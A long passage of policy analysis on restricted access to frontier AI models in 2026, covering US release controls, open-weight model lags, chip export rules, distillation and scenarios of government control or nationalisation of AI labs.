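The arrangement lacks most of what makes a licence tolerable for companies. A restaurant that wants to sell alcohol can look up the rules, apply, get an answer and appeal a refusal, but a lab can't look up the test for a covered model because the test is classified. Conner worries that a president could use this secrecy to favour a company in which his family had invested, or to give only one political party a new model before an election. These abuses are hypothetical, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The article calls on Congress to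 give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

In its statement on the June directive, Anthropic similarly supported a government power to block unsafe releases, as long as a law set out a fair and transparent process. It disagreed that one narrow way around a model's safeguards was enough reason to withdraw the model, saying that every model on the market has such weaknesses.

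Whether the "de facto" label is accurate depends on what would happen to a lab that ignored a request, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tried ignoring one. Export controls give the government a strong threat, but a lab could challenge their use in court. A ban on foreign users also wouldn't legally stop labs from selling to Americans once they could tell American users from foreign ones.

### From August to December

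According to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), the White House showed its finished framework for evaluating AI models to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August and had no plans to publish it. The companies at the meeting agreed to take part. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that the public and much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered, what thresholds it used or who the trusted partners were. A small lab could therefore spend months on a model without knowing whether the government would want to review it.

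The framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that some technical detail should stay secret, but argues that officials could still publish which kinds of capabilities bring a model under the framework and what standard of evidence they apply. One of the open questions Conner listed in October was whether the framework prevents labs from sharing models with other governments. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

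On 29 September AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of any kind.) According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), one of its aims was to encourage steps like Anthropic's decision to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These promises concern how labs manage risk and don't settle who can buy a model, though an auditor's findings could influence a later decision to restrict one.

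Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It put Fable on general sale but limited Mythos to customers approved through its verification programmes. Anthropic had promised in June to give officials early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so the government may well have tested the new models before release. Outsiders can't tell whether any testing delayed the launch.

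Three weeks later, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Its chief executive, Amodei, announced the pause with other voluntary measures and proposed a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing. Models already on sale remain available. Because the pause applies only to general release, approved security teams and biologists may still get new models.

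At the start of December, nearly anyone can buy a frontier model for ordinary work such as programming or contract review. A customer who wants fewer limits on security or biology needs the lab's approval. The lab decides when the public can buy a new model, after consulting officials under rules that customers can't read.

### Leicht's case for lasting scarcity

In *Cut Off*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that access to the best AI will soon be scarce and selective. The essay appeared after Anthropic and OpenAI had limited access to their security models but before it was clear what the US government would do. Leicht describes three pressures that strengthen one another.

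The first is security. Labs want to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and stop rivals from copying their models through distillation. Leicht thinks a lab can't earn back its research costs if a follower copies each model within six months. Labs will therefore demand more proof of identity and watch customers more closely. Governments have another reason to want early access, because an intelligence agency might know of flaws in foreign software and want to use them before a new model helps someone fix them.

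A shortage of compute makes these restrictions cheaper for labs. Suppose customers want 1,500 trillion tokens a month and a lab has chips to serve only 1,000 trillion. It can turn away a third of the demand and still sell everything it can produce. If it later has enough chips to serve all 1,500 trillion, turning away the same customers loses it 500 trillion tokens of sales a month, or $2 billion in profit at $4 per million tokens.

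Once the government helps decide who gets access, it can use that power for other purposes. Leicht points out that the Trump administration often links unrelated issues in negotiations, and expects some administration to use AI access as leverage in the same way. The government might also give American companies priority for scarce tokens. That would make foreign customers less valuable to a lab, so the lab would have less reason to resist the next restriction.

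Leicht predicted that a new model would go first to US national security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to companies that had passed strict checks. Everyone else would get it months later, many of them only through products such as chatbots. GPT-5.6 followed the first part of this path closely. Officials saw it for about a month, then around 20 approved companies used it, and the public got it last. The partial return of Mythos 5 favoured American organisations, as Leicht expected. OpenAI's tiers put the tightest limits on its newest models.

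The rest of the prediction has been less accurate. The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, not months, and got it through the API as well as in ChatGPT. The best model has also not become steadily more expensive, although Leicht thought it would. Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos Preview but costs 68% less per token than Preview did seven months earlier. OpenAI's input price, however, doubled between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

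The compute part of the argument also depends on how long the shortage lasts. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to future capacity. If that capacity arrives faster than demand grows, excluding customers will cost the company money, and labs will have a stronger reason to argue against restrictions. Leicht would welcome this, and recommends building many more data centres. The essay also suggests that US allies offer cheap energy to data centres on their territory in return for guaranteed access to frontier models.

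### Objections to restricting access

Restrictions on American labs may do little for security if attackers can get similar models elsewhere. The Next Web reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark on the day it launched in July. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, called this "concerning" and warned that other countries would not follow American rules. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argued that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their models abroad.

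One good benchmark result doesn't mean Kimi K3 is equally useful to a hacker. Early access can also help defenders even if attackers catch up a few months later, because defenders can repair some flaws in the meantime. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, according to Anthropic. But Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, so a head start helps only if software makers can keep up.

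The computer scientist Andrew Ng has a more general objection to restricting AI models. When California was considering an AI safety bill in 2024, he argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful applications rather than the underlying technology. An electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and it makes more sense to control the bombs than the motors. By that reasoning, the government should prosecute hackers rather than restrict which customers the labs can serve. Section 4 of Trump's order partly does this by telling the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

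Ng's approach would spare millions of harmless users from restrictions meant for a few criminals. But prosecution comes after the damage, and many attackers live in countries that won't extradite them. The tiers that labs now use are a compromise. They leave the general-purpose model on sale and restrict one kind of work, although the filters also block some legitimate requests.

### How long customers waited

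Most of the restricted models reached the public fairly soon, at least in a filtered version.

| Model | Access for selected customers | General sale | Delay for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Never, but Fable 5 followed on 9 June | 63 days |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May | Never, but GPT-5.5 was already on sale | None for GPT-5.5 |
| Fable 5 | Not applicable | 9 June, withdrawn 12 June, restored 1 July | 19 days off sale |
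| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Never so far, but Fable 5.2 came out the same day | None for Fable 5.2 |

The first delay was longer than 63 days, because many Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it. Fable 5 was on sale for only three days before the shutdown, so the public didn't get lasting access to a model of this class until 1 July, 85 days after the announcement.

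The government's effect on the release of GPT-5.6 is harder to measure. OpenAI had planned to release it to everyone on 26 June, so the request delayed public access by 13 days. If the month of meetings before that also delayed the launch, the total delay could be as long as six weeks. OpenAI would probably have spent some of that month on testing anyway, since it held GPT-4 back for much longer without any government request.

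A delay of 13 days takes up about 7% of the six months in which a model earns most of its money, a loss that a lab can absorb. The 19-day shutdown of Fable 5 probably did more damage per day, because it came without warning after customers had begun to build on the model. A business can plan around a later launch date much more easily than it can replace a model without notice.

Some customers are still waiting. A security start-up without approval can buy Fable 5.2, but the filters block much of the work the start-up would want it for. The start-up has now gone eight months without the abilities that Glasswing's partners got in April, and some of those partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products that may compete with its own.

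Anthropic's current pause could also last longer than any of these delays, because it has no fixed end date and will continue until the filters are good enough. The company will be under pressure to end it quickly, because it earns most of its revenue from models no more than six months old, and Fable 5.2 will reach that age in May 2027. If OpenAI or Google puts a clearly better model on general sale before then, Anthropic will have to choose between losing customers and releasing a model sooner than it wanted to.

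## Could open-weight models keep access open if labs or governments restrict it?

When the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could switch the model off for everyone because it controlled access to every copy. Nobody can do that to an open-weight model, because once a developer publishes the weights, any company with enough chips can download them and sell access through its own API. If one host stops selling, its customers can move to another, in a different country if necessary.

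Companies that host an open-weight model have no training costs to recover, and they all sell the same model, so none can charge much above serving cost for long. That limits what closed labs can charge for the same work. In the earlier example of a $100 job, a lab whose model succeeds 95% of the time can charge up to $6 while a rival sells a model that succeeds 90% of the time for $1, its serving cost. If the rival stops selling, the lab can charge nearly $95. But if the rival's model is open-weight, other hosts will keep selling it for about $1 even if its developer goes bankrupt, so the lab still can't charge more than $6. The lab can charge more for harder jobs, up to $36 if the open model succeeds only 60% of the time and the lab's still succeeds 95% of the time.

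### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by counting the days from when a closed model with an equal or better score first went on public sale to when the open model's weights were published. The scores come from an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By 3 December Kimi still led the open models, with a score of 337 against Fable 5.2's 368, and its lag had grown to 93 days.

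The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. If Moonshot were the only serious open developer and released a model every six months, each 64 days behind at launch, users of open models would be about five months behind on average and about eight months just before each launch.

Open models show no clear sign of catching up. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at launch in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind this summer. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

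Other estimates of the lag depend on what the researchers tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate results for general ability, security and visual reasoning. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can finish. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. ORF Middle East, a think tank, cites the US government's evaluation of DeepSeek V4.

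| What researchers compared | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task completed | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
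| DeepSeek V4, US government tests | about 8 months | ORF Middle East |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public scores overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because their developers train more heavily for well-known tests. A four-month lag can still be substantial. Epoch AI equates the average gap in ability with the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These figures also exclude any stronger models that labs were using only in-house.

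### Hacking skills

Moonshot deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and practice exercises. It said it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the changes.

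The previous model scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). So Moonshot still gave the public a much better hacking tool than before. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, and a well-funded attacker could probably restore some of the missing skill.

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 because of the same risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It released them in late August. In October, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study Firefox security fixes that were already public but hadn't yet reached users' browsers. The model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

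A security start-up that lacks Anthropic's approval can use GLM-5.3 instead. It can run the model on its own chips, where no lab can block a request, and get capabilities that closed models had six to seven months earlier. Criminals can do the same, so each improvement in open models gives governments another reason to restrict them. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against one.

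### Who pays for the next open model?

Hosts can keep selling an old model indefinitely, but a new one needs a developer willing to pay for training. If anyone can host the new model without paying the developer, the developer can't charge much more than the cost of serving it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

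Open developers use much less computing than the leaders. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 that GPT-5 scored five and a half months earlier. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5.

Some developers can also profit in other ways. Amazon rents out data centres, so a good free model can bring it customers. Nvidia sells chips, and Tunguz reports that it has committed $26 billion to open models over five years. Moonshot and Z.ai have no comparable business.

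Developers could recover the cost of open-weight models by charging the companies that host them. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, found that leading Chinese developers have tightened their licences this year, while Google and Meta have switched to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Companies that sell access to Kimi K3 need a commercial agreement with Moonshot, and MiniMax requires one for its M3 model above a revenue threshold. If Moonshot spent $600 million on a model and hosts sold 500 trillion tokens a month for six months, a fee of 20 cents per million tokens would recover the cost. Competition would then push prices down to the cost of serving the model plus the fee, which might be small enough that customers would hardly notice it. But Moonshot would also gain the power to refuse a host.

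Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 targets only the largest hosts. The model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, lists a custom licence instead of the standard MIT licence Z.ai used before. Under the clause quoted by Brand and Lambert, a company that sells access to models must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the condition applies to hosts whose customers have real control over the model's inputs, settings or training data, and some finished products are exempt.

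Amazon, Microsoft and Google are above the threshold, while most specialist hosts are far below it. Small hosts can therefore keep competing with each other, but many large companies prefer to buy through the big clouds. Brand and Lambert also point out that the licence doesn't define "affiliates", so a small host with a large corporate owner can't be sure whether it needs a review. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash without these conditions.

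A developer can also stop publishing its best models, since it has more to lose by giving a model away once customers would pay well for it. Alibaba surprised Brand and Lambert by releasing its largest Qwen3.8 model openly, though the model performed worse than others of its size. Its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, was closed at launch in mid-November. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported Alibaba's claim that its performance rivalled that of Anthropic and OpenAI. Two releases don't establish a policy, and Alibaba could still publish the weights.

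### Chips and governments

US export rules have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese labs could still rent chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to prevent this, according to the Commerce Department bureau that issued it (BIS, 2026).

As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. The threshold is a combined performance score of 12 million, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, that many chips would take about seven months to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the company's newer models probably need much more computing. Linked data centres count together, so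 splitting the work between them doesn't avoid the threshold. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence.

Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases but expects to take 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In the earlier example, a 12-month gap would raise the average lag from five months to eight, and the lag just before a launch from eight months to 14. This assumes Moonshot would still launch only 64 days behind, which would be harder with fewer chips. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the launch could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed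 sources.

The rule doesn't appear to affect an American host that runs Kimi for American customers, because that host isn't providing computing to a Chinese company. It could hinder future models but doesn't affect those already published. The rule also formally abolished an export category for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created.

China could restrict releases too. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws, AsiaOne reports. It is unclear whether a general programming model would count as such a tool, or whether publishing its weights would count as exporting it. Read broadly, the proposal could cover most leading Chinese models.

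China's government has shown that it will stop AI businesses from leaving its control. In April it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from Beijing to Singapore. But open models have won Chinese developers many users abroad. ORF Middle East puts their share of OpenRouter's weekly tokens at over 45% in April, up from under 2% in October 2024. If the government banned publishing weights, it would lose much of the influence that comes with those users.

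If Chinese releases stopped, customers would have to rely on American open models, which were about three months further behind at the start of December by Raschka's measure.

### Copying from closed models

Distillation may partly explain how open developers keep up so cheaply. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Leicht cites reports that distillation helped developers such as DeepSeek stay within six to nine months of the frontier.

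Nobody outside the companies can easily check who controlled those accounts. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much they improved the Chinese models. Copying would be expected to make training cheap, but better methods could too. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* treats as a major reason for its low cost.

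Recent delays in Chinese model rollouts suggest that copying did matter. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delays partly to OpenAI's and Anthropic's new blocks on distillation. But the blocks tightened at about the same time as the chip rule, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

It is hard to block copiers without burdening ordinary customers. The accounts in Anthropic's complaint averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a developer testing a new product could easily reach. To catch such accounts, a lab has to find out who its customers are and which accounts belong together. Besides identity checks, Leicht expects tighter default limits and conditions that depend on a customer's country. A well-funded copier could get around some of these by hiring intermediaries, while a student without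 the right documents might lose access.

If closed labs stopped selling their best models, open developers would have to make more of the improvements themselves, just when customers most needed an alternative.

### Older abilities and the frontier

Open-weight models can keep older abilities cheap. DeepSeek V4 launched at about a seventh of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to ORF Middle East. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year earlier or less. A law firm satisfied with how today's open models review contracts can expect to keep using them cheaply, even if no one publishes another. The model's legal knowledge would slowly go out of date, but the firm could give it new laws and cases with each contract.

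ORF Middle East argues that open models are already good enough for most business work, and that once models are good enough, customers choose mainly on price. Spending doesn't support this yet, since nearly all the revenue still goes to closed models. Interconnects argues more convincingly that open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

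Open models do much less to keep access to frontier models open. In fields such as trading, a model from three months ago may already be too weak, and faster AI research would widen the gap. Open developers also depend on rented chips and, to an uncertain extent, on access to the closed models they are trying to match. Because Moonshot decided to filter its training data, customers may wait longest for open models with the abilities that closed labs restrict.

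So far, restrictions on general sales have ended well before open models could catch up. Open models would matter more if a restriction lasted a year. By then, hosting companies would probably be selling open models as good as the closed labs' older products for little more than the cost of running them, and a lab that still refused to sell anything newer could charge little more than that for its older models.

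## Would governments take over advanced AI or pool it in a consortium?

In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's two best models off the market without owning any of the company. A government can decide who uses advanced AI without buying or seizing a lab, though it might take one over for other reasons, such as collecting the profits or protecting the technology from foreign spies.

People often call a government takeover "nationalisation". The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word can obscure more important questions, such as who holds the model, who decides when to release it and who gets access. A government can take over some of these decisions and leave the rest to the lab.

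### Six forms of control

The table lists six forms of state control, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form of control | Who owns the model | Who pays for compute | Who chooses the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of releases | The lab | The lab | The lab, once the government agrees |
| Priority purchase | The lab | The lab, though the government pays for what it uses | The government goes first, and the lab chooses the rest |
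| State shareholding | The lab, which the state partly owns | The lab | The lab's managers, who answer partly to the state |
| Direction of private labs | The lab | The lab, often with public help | The lab, within the state's instructions |
| Single national project | The state, or a company it sponsors | Mostly taxpayers | The government |
| International body | Member states, perhaps with private investors | The members and investors | The members, by vote |

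The United States already has an informal version of the first. The second could squeeze out ordinary customers even without a ban. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government make companies fill its orders before anyone else's. jhallard notes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that officials used it to redirect medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. If labs could serve 1,000 trillion tokens a month and the government ordered 300 trillion, 700 trillion would be left for everyone else.

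A shareholding would give the state part of the profits, but the state's influence would depend on how many votes the shares carried. With a 5% stake, the US government would probably have less say over who could buy the company's AI than it already has through export controls, so the table's order is only approximate. Ownership could also bias the government's other decisions. If it held shares in OpenAI but not in Anthropic, it would have a financial reason to approve OpenAI's models faster.

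American defence companies are an example of government direction without ownership. Private shareholders own Lockheed Martin, but as Bostrom points out, the government is the main buyer of such companies' products. It also controls security clearances, limits what the companies share with foreigners and stations its own staff at their facilities.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had much less power over Anthropic as a customer. The two signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The whole contract was worth about 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, so the company could afford to lose it.

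Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use its AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it for defence work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

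Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic hand over its technology on the government's terms, according to Claw Times's summary of an article in The Atlantic. Demanding the company's product and calling the company a security risk both address the worry that Anthropic could alter or withdraw a model the military relied on, even though the two measures seem contradictory. That couldn't happen if the Pentagon had its own copy of the model or stopped using Claude.

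Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had made its two designations under separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security functions. Anthropic said it was considering a further challenge.

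Similar reasoning could apply to any lab that sells access to a model but keeps the weights. It gives the military a reason to demand its own copies, or to buy only from labs that accept its terms. But the government hasn't acted consistently on this fear. In early June, reports suggested that the NSA, part of the same department, was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review.

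### Proposals for a public stake

On 5 June President Trump said that the government might take direct stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar argument days earlier. The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM but had no legal mechanism for doing the same with AI labs, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

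OpenAI has proposed donating between 1% and 5% of its shares to start a public wealth fund, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. At OpenAI's June valuation of about $850 billion, those shares would be worth between $8.5 billion and $42.5 billion. A stake that small would share some of the money but give the government little control. A 50% stake might let the government appoint directors and, through them, influence whom OpenAI serves, though much would depend on whether other shareholders had extra votes.

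### Forecasts of a takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought AI would soon become far more capable than people and decide which countries had military superiority. He argued that a start-up could not protect such a technology from foreign spies and that no government would let one control it. He expected the leading researchers to end up working together in a secure location, though the labs might join through contracts and partnerships rather than formal nationalization.

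The deadline hasn't passed, so the forecast could still prove correct. Aschenbrenner was right that security officials would become much more involved, since the NSA now helps decide which models need government attention. But the labs haven't merged their work, and they still compete to sell models to the public. The Pentagon has spent much of 2026 trying to remove one of the leading labs from its systems, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to combine them.

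A rival forecast, often called "soft nationalisation", is that control will grow through many smaller measures, with outright seizure as a last resort. The Cairo Review describes four stages:

1. The government requires labs to report on their models and large computing clusters.
2. It attaches conditions to releases, such as limits on who can use a model.
3. It brings labs into military and intelligence work, and decides who gets priority for chips and power.
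4. It takes over a lab, if the earlier measures fail or a crisis occurs.

The United States has done some of the first three. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to require safety-test results from developers of powerful models. In 2026 the Trump administration helped choose the first customers for GPT-5.6. The Cairo Review judged in mid-2026 that the country was not close to formal nationalisation, and nothing since clearly contradicts that.

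Soft nationalisation has been the better forecast so far, but it is much harder to prove wrong. Almost any new rule counts in its favour, including reporting requirements that would seem ordinary in banking or aviation. A stricter test would be whether the government regularly decides whom labs may serve for routine work such as contract review, which it does not do as of the start of December.

### Reasons to go further

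A military that depends on a model will want a guarantee of continued access. If commanders used a lab's AI to plan operations, an outage or a change in the lab's policy could put soldiers at risk. The government could get that guarantee through a contract, as it does for aircraft, but the dispute with Anthropic shows how such a contract can break down.

Governments might also take over AI because people on both the left and the right fear private power. Steve Bannon's right-wing programme *War Room* has attacked AI companies for concentrating power in the hands of a few technologists, according to Lichtenberg. On the left, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for the state to expropriate the labs and describes their technology as "a weapon of mass destruction". Bostrom thinks AI companies could be more vulnerable to expropriation than defence contractors, which protect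 themselves partly by spreading factories across important political districts. AI companies will probably employ few people for their size and may be blamed for job losses.

A lab's financial failure could also lead to a takeover. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* calls for this in its title. The government might buy a failing lab cheaply and present the purchase as a rescue. Such a takeover looks unlikely for Anthropic soon, given its large cash reserves.

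The Cairo Review lists four events that could make the US government want more control:

- A model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, for example in hacking or biology.
- Officials learn too late about a major advance.
- The military comes to depend on frontier models.
- China makes a breakthrough.

The first has partly happened already with Mythos, and the government responded by restricting access.

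### What stands in the way

Buying half of OpenAI would have cost the US government about $425 billion at the company's June valuation, and the constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. But the price is a weaker obstacle than it seems, because the government can restrict a lab's sales without buying it, and a crisis could make the shares much cheaper.

In 2025 Bostrom knew of no national government running a frontier AI project. A government could take over a lab's buildings, chips and weights more easily than it could keep the researchers, who could resign. Losing them would matter because a lab's value depends on its next model as much as its current one. The government could instead hire the existing teams as contractors, but the labs would then keep much of their independence.

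The ownership of AI labs would also complicate a government takeover. Google's AI lab belongs to a company that runs a search engine and a cloud business, so the government would have to separate the lab or take over the other businesses too. Pension funds and wealthy individuals with shares in the labs would also have reason to oppose a seizure.

Opposition to state ownership, like support for it, crosses party lines. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Rand Paul, a libertarian Republican senator, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, have both criticised the Trump administration for picking winners and losers. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) discusses two economists' proposal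 to nationalise parts of the industry and concludes that the state would do better as a referee than as the main player.

The best reason to doubt a takeover is that the government can get most of what it wants without one. It can test models, delay releases, keep technology out of China and buy services for the military while investors pay for the chips. Ownership would also make it responsible for the losses and the models' errors.

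That argument depends on officials having time to write rules and labs having time to follow them. Bostrom points out that regulation takes time to draft and introduce, while AI could advance very quickly once it speeds up its own development. A government that feared losing control within weeks might put its own officials inside a lab, and would probably worry much less about cost or legal challenges. A takeover is therefore unlikely now but would become much more likely after a catastrophe or a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

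### Limits that leave labs in private hands

At the end of November 2026, the heads of two leading labs proposed limits on AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a law that would require independent evaluators inside labs, limit how fast AI can improve itself and slow progress at the frontier. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each limit.

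Under these plans, labs would keep their models, their revenue and most decisions about customers. This suits the people proposing them, but the plans could still address some of the security concerns that might otherwise lead to a takeover. They would mainly affect how soon customers got the next model.

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary agreements and case-by-case decisions to binding public rules. President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. But his administration is not necessarily against government control, since it had already forced Fable 5 off the market and discussed owning part of the labs.

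### How China directs its labs

China's government has more power over private companies than the US government does, but it hasn't nationalised its leading labs. The Cairo Review calls its approach "state steering". Officials can require model registration, review security and tell companies informally what the government wants. They can also influence labs by buying AI services and allocating compute. State-owned companies are investing in computing centres, and the current five-year plan includes nationwide monitoring of AI and government purchases of computing services.

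Chinese officials have so many ways to influence a lab that they gain little by owning it. A takeover could also damage the lab, which depends on talented engineers, commercial customers and the freedom to experiment. If its best researchers left, cheap access to state computing centres might not make up for the loss.

According to the Cairo Review, Beijing might take tougher measures if an indispensable lab resisted guidance, if AI caused a serious security or political incident, or if a crisis broke out over Taiwan. Other possible triggers are an American breakthrough and labs moving too much of their computing abroad. Even then, the Review predicts tighter licences and compulsory government access before formal seizure. Foreign customers could suffer well before that if Beijing told labs to stop publishing open-weight models.

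American and Chinese measures can also reinforce each other. Chinese analysts see the Pentagon dispute as evidence that Washington won't let a private company's values override national security, while many American analysts already regard Chinese labs as effectively nationalised. Both views are partly true, but each gives the analysts' own government a reason to tighten control. According to The Cairo Review, there is no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work, whereas American labs openly supply the Pentagon.

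### One Western project or several?

A national project could merge the leading labs into one. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's best guess in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is that doing this in the West would do more harm than good, but they stress that they are very uncertain.

One argument for merging AI labs is that they would no longer have to rush to beat each other. But China might respond by centralising its own work and speeding up, and without rivals a Western project would have less reason to compete on safety. A merged project could also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, which might cancel out the advantage of having all the chips in one place.

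Security is another argument for a national project. One set of weights is easier to guard than five, and the project could use the government's best protection. But spies would try harder to steal from it, and a very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate labs do now. The government could also require strong security at every lab without merging them.

Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentrated power. A single project could keep its best model to itself without losing customers to rivals, and a small group inside the project could use its exclusive access to seize power. A government takeover wouldn't have to end the public API, because the project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell API access. But the people in charge could drop that policy without losing business to a rival.

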